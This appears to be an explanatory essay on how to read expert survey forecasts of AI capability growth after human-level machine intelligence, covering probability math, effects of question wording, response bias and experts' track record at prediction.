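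In an earlier version of that scenario, AI has abilities well above the human range by 2030, compressing years of research into days or weeks and outcompeting any human software engineer. The panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, initially presented the experts' average answer as a 23 per cent chance of this scenario. But the question asked what share of panelists would later pick "rapid" as the best description of events. A panelist who was certain progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23 per cent.

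### Reading 10 and 60 per cent

It is tempting to see an expected pause in AI Impacts' two figures, since so little of the probability falls in the first two years. But two years is a short time. Suppose the chance of machines becoming vastly better is the same in every year after HLMI, provided it hasn't happened already. The chance that it happens within t years is then

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

At a constant yearly rate λ, a 60 per cent chance within thirty years makes λ about 0.031 and gives a 6 per cent chance within the first two years. The respondents' median for those two years was slightly higher, at 10 per cent.

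Researchers could arrive at these numbers from quite different beliefs. One might expect AI to stall near human level until someone finds a new method, and see a 60 per cent chance of that happening within thirty years. Another might expect steady growth but be unsure whether thirty years is long enough for AI to become "vastly better". A third might have no firm view, and spread the probability over an explosion, slow growth and a permanent ceiling. Thorstad expects self-improvement to run into diminishing returns, which also fits a low two-year figure but doesn't imply a low ceiling.

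Asking about five, ten and twenty years after HLMI as well would show when people expect machines to become "vastly better" than humans. But machines could reach that level on the same date through steady growth or through a stall followed by a jump. To distinguish the two, a survey would have to ask how capable the machines will be along the way. Suppose HLMI starts level with one expert and "vastly better" means matching a thousand. If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate and matches a thousand experts after thirty years, it would match ten after the first decade.

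| Possible question | Stall, then a new method | Steady growth | Doubt about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many experts will one system match after 10 years? | about 1 | about 10 | from 1 to over 1,000 |
| Will there be five years with almost no improvement? | probably | probably not | could go either way |
| Could machines never become vastly better? | unlikely | unlikely | a serious possibility |

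A system meets the definition of HLMI only when it beats human workers at *every* task, and it is "vastly better at all professions" only when that is true of its weakest profession. Because AI ability is uneven, someone could answer 10 per cent while expecting machines to be far above people in most fields on the day HLMI arrived. The definition of HLMI also includes cost, so some respondents may have counted a machine as "vastly better" if it was no more skilled but vastly cheaper.

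The medians also don't show how much researchers disagree. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, 26 per cent of respondents called the explosion argument "quite unlikely" to be correct and 12 per cent called it "quite likely". Only 51 per cent gave it more than a 40 per cent chance, so the median was only just in the "about even" band. That share was 54 per cent in 2022. The argument is only that the feedback loop *could* speed up technology tenfold, so a respondent can accept it without expecting that to happen.

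In their thirty-year answers, respondents gave much faster technological progress an 80 per cent chance, but vastly better machines only 60 per cent. Some apparently expect AI to transform technology without any system being vastly better than a person at everything. Large numbers of fast, cheap copies of a system could do that, and Google DeepMind's researchers likewise judge a plateau near human level unlikely for collectives of AI systems. If respondents had this in mind, their doubts about "vastly better" machines don't imply that they expect AI's total output to level off.

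### How much weight the answers deserve

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to the latest survey. About a tenth (2,052) replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses. If half of the respondents held some view, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 5 to 95 per cent, though the true bias is probably much smaller. Grace and colleagues checked who took part in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But such a check can compare only known characteristics, such as where people work, so it cannot show whether people who find the subject exciting are more likely to reply.

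Wording is a more serious problem. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two should arrive at nearly the same time, yet the dates for a 50 per cent chance were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In the 2024 survey the dates were still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. A question about AI thirty years after HLMI is hard to interpret when changing "tasks" to "occupations" can shift the answer by twice that long.

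The format of a question also affects the answers. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' question about vastly better machines uses fixed periods, so if the same effect applies, asking "how many years until an even chance?" would produce a shorter gap. Wording does not always have such a large effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, of four differently worded questions about human extinction or something similar, three had a median of 5 per cent and one had a median of 10 per cent.

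Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published HLMI dates depend on how analysts fit curves to people's answers and then combine them. This matters less for the gap, because respondents gave the probabilities behind the two-year and thirty-year medians directly. They may not have thought much about these probabilities, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what respondents imagine 2048 or 2057 would be like if machines could beat people at every task by 2047, and finds this the weirdest part of the exercise.

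Experts have also underestimated recent progress. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. For 15 of 18 milestones that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, however, AI researchers in the later surveys predicted later dates than the 2016 group had.

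If experts tend to underestimate how fast AI improves, the two-year figure is probably too low. The thirty-year figure would be less affected, because even an expert who assumed half the true pace would expect a lot of progress in thirty years. But underestimating speed is weak evidence that experts are also wrong about where capability will level off.

People at the leading laboratories might know better, since they work with systems outsiders have not seen, but they also have money at stake. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. His company raises capital partly on such expectations, and many of its employees own shares. These interests are a reason to give their forecasts less weight than their access to new models would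 otherwise justify, though they don't prove the forecasts wrong. AI Impacts believes such researchers are probably under-represented in its latest sample, because their employers now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The survey may therefore have missed some of the best-informed people and some of the most biased.
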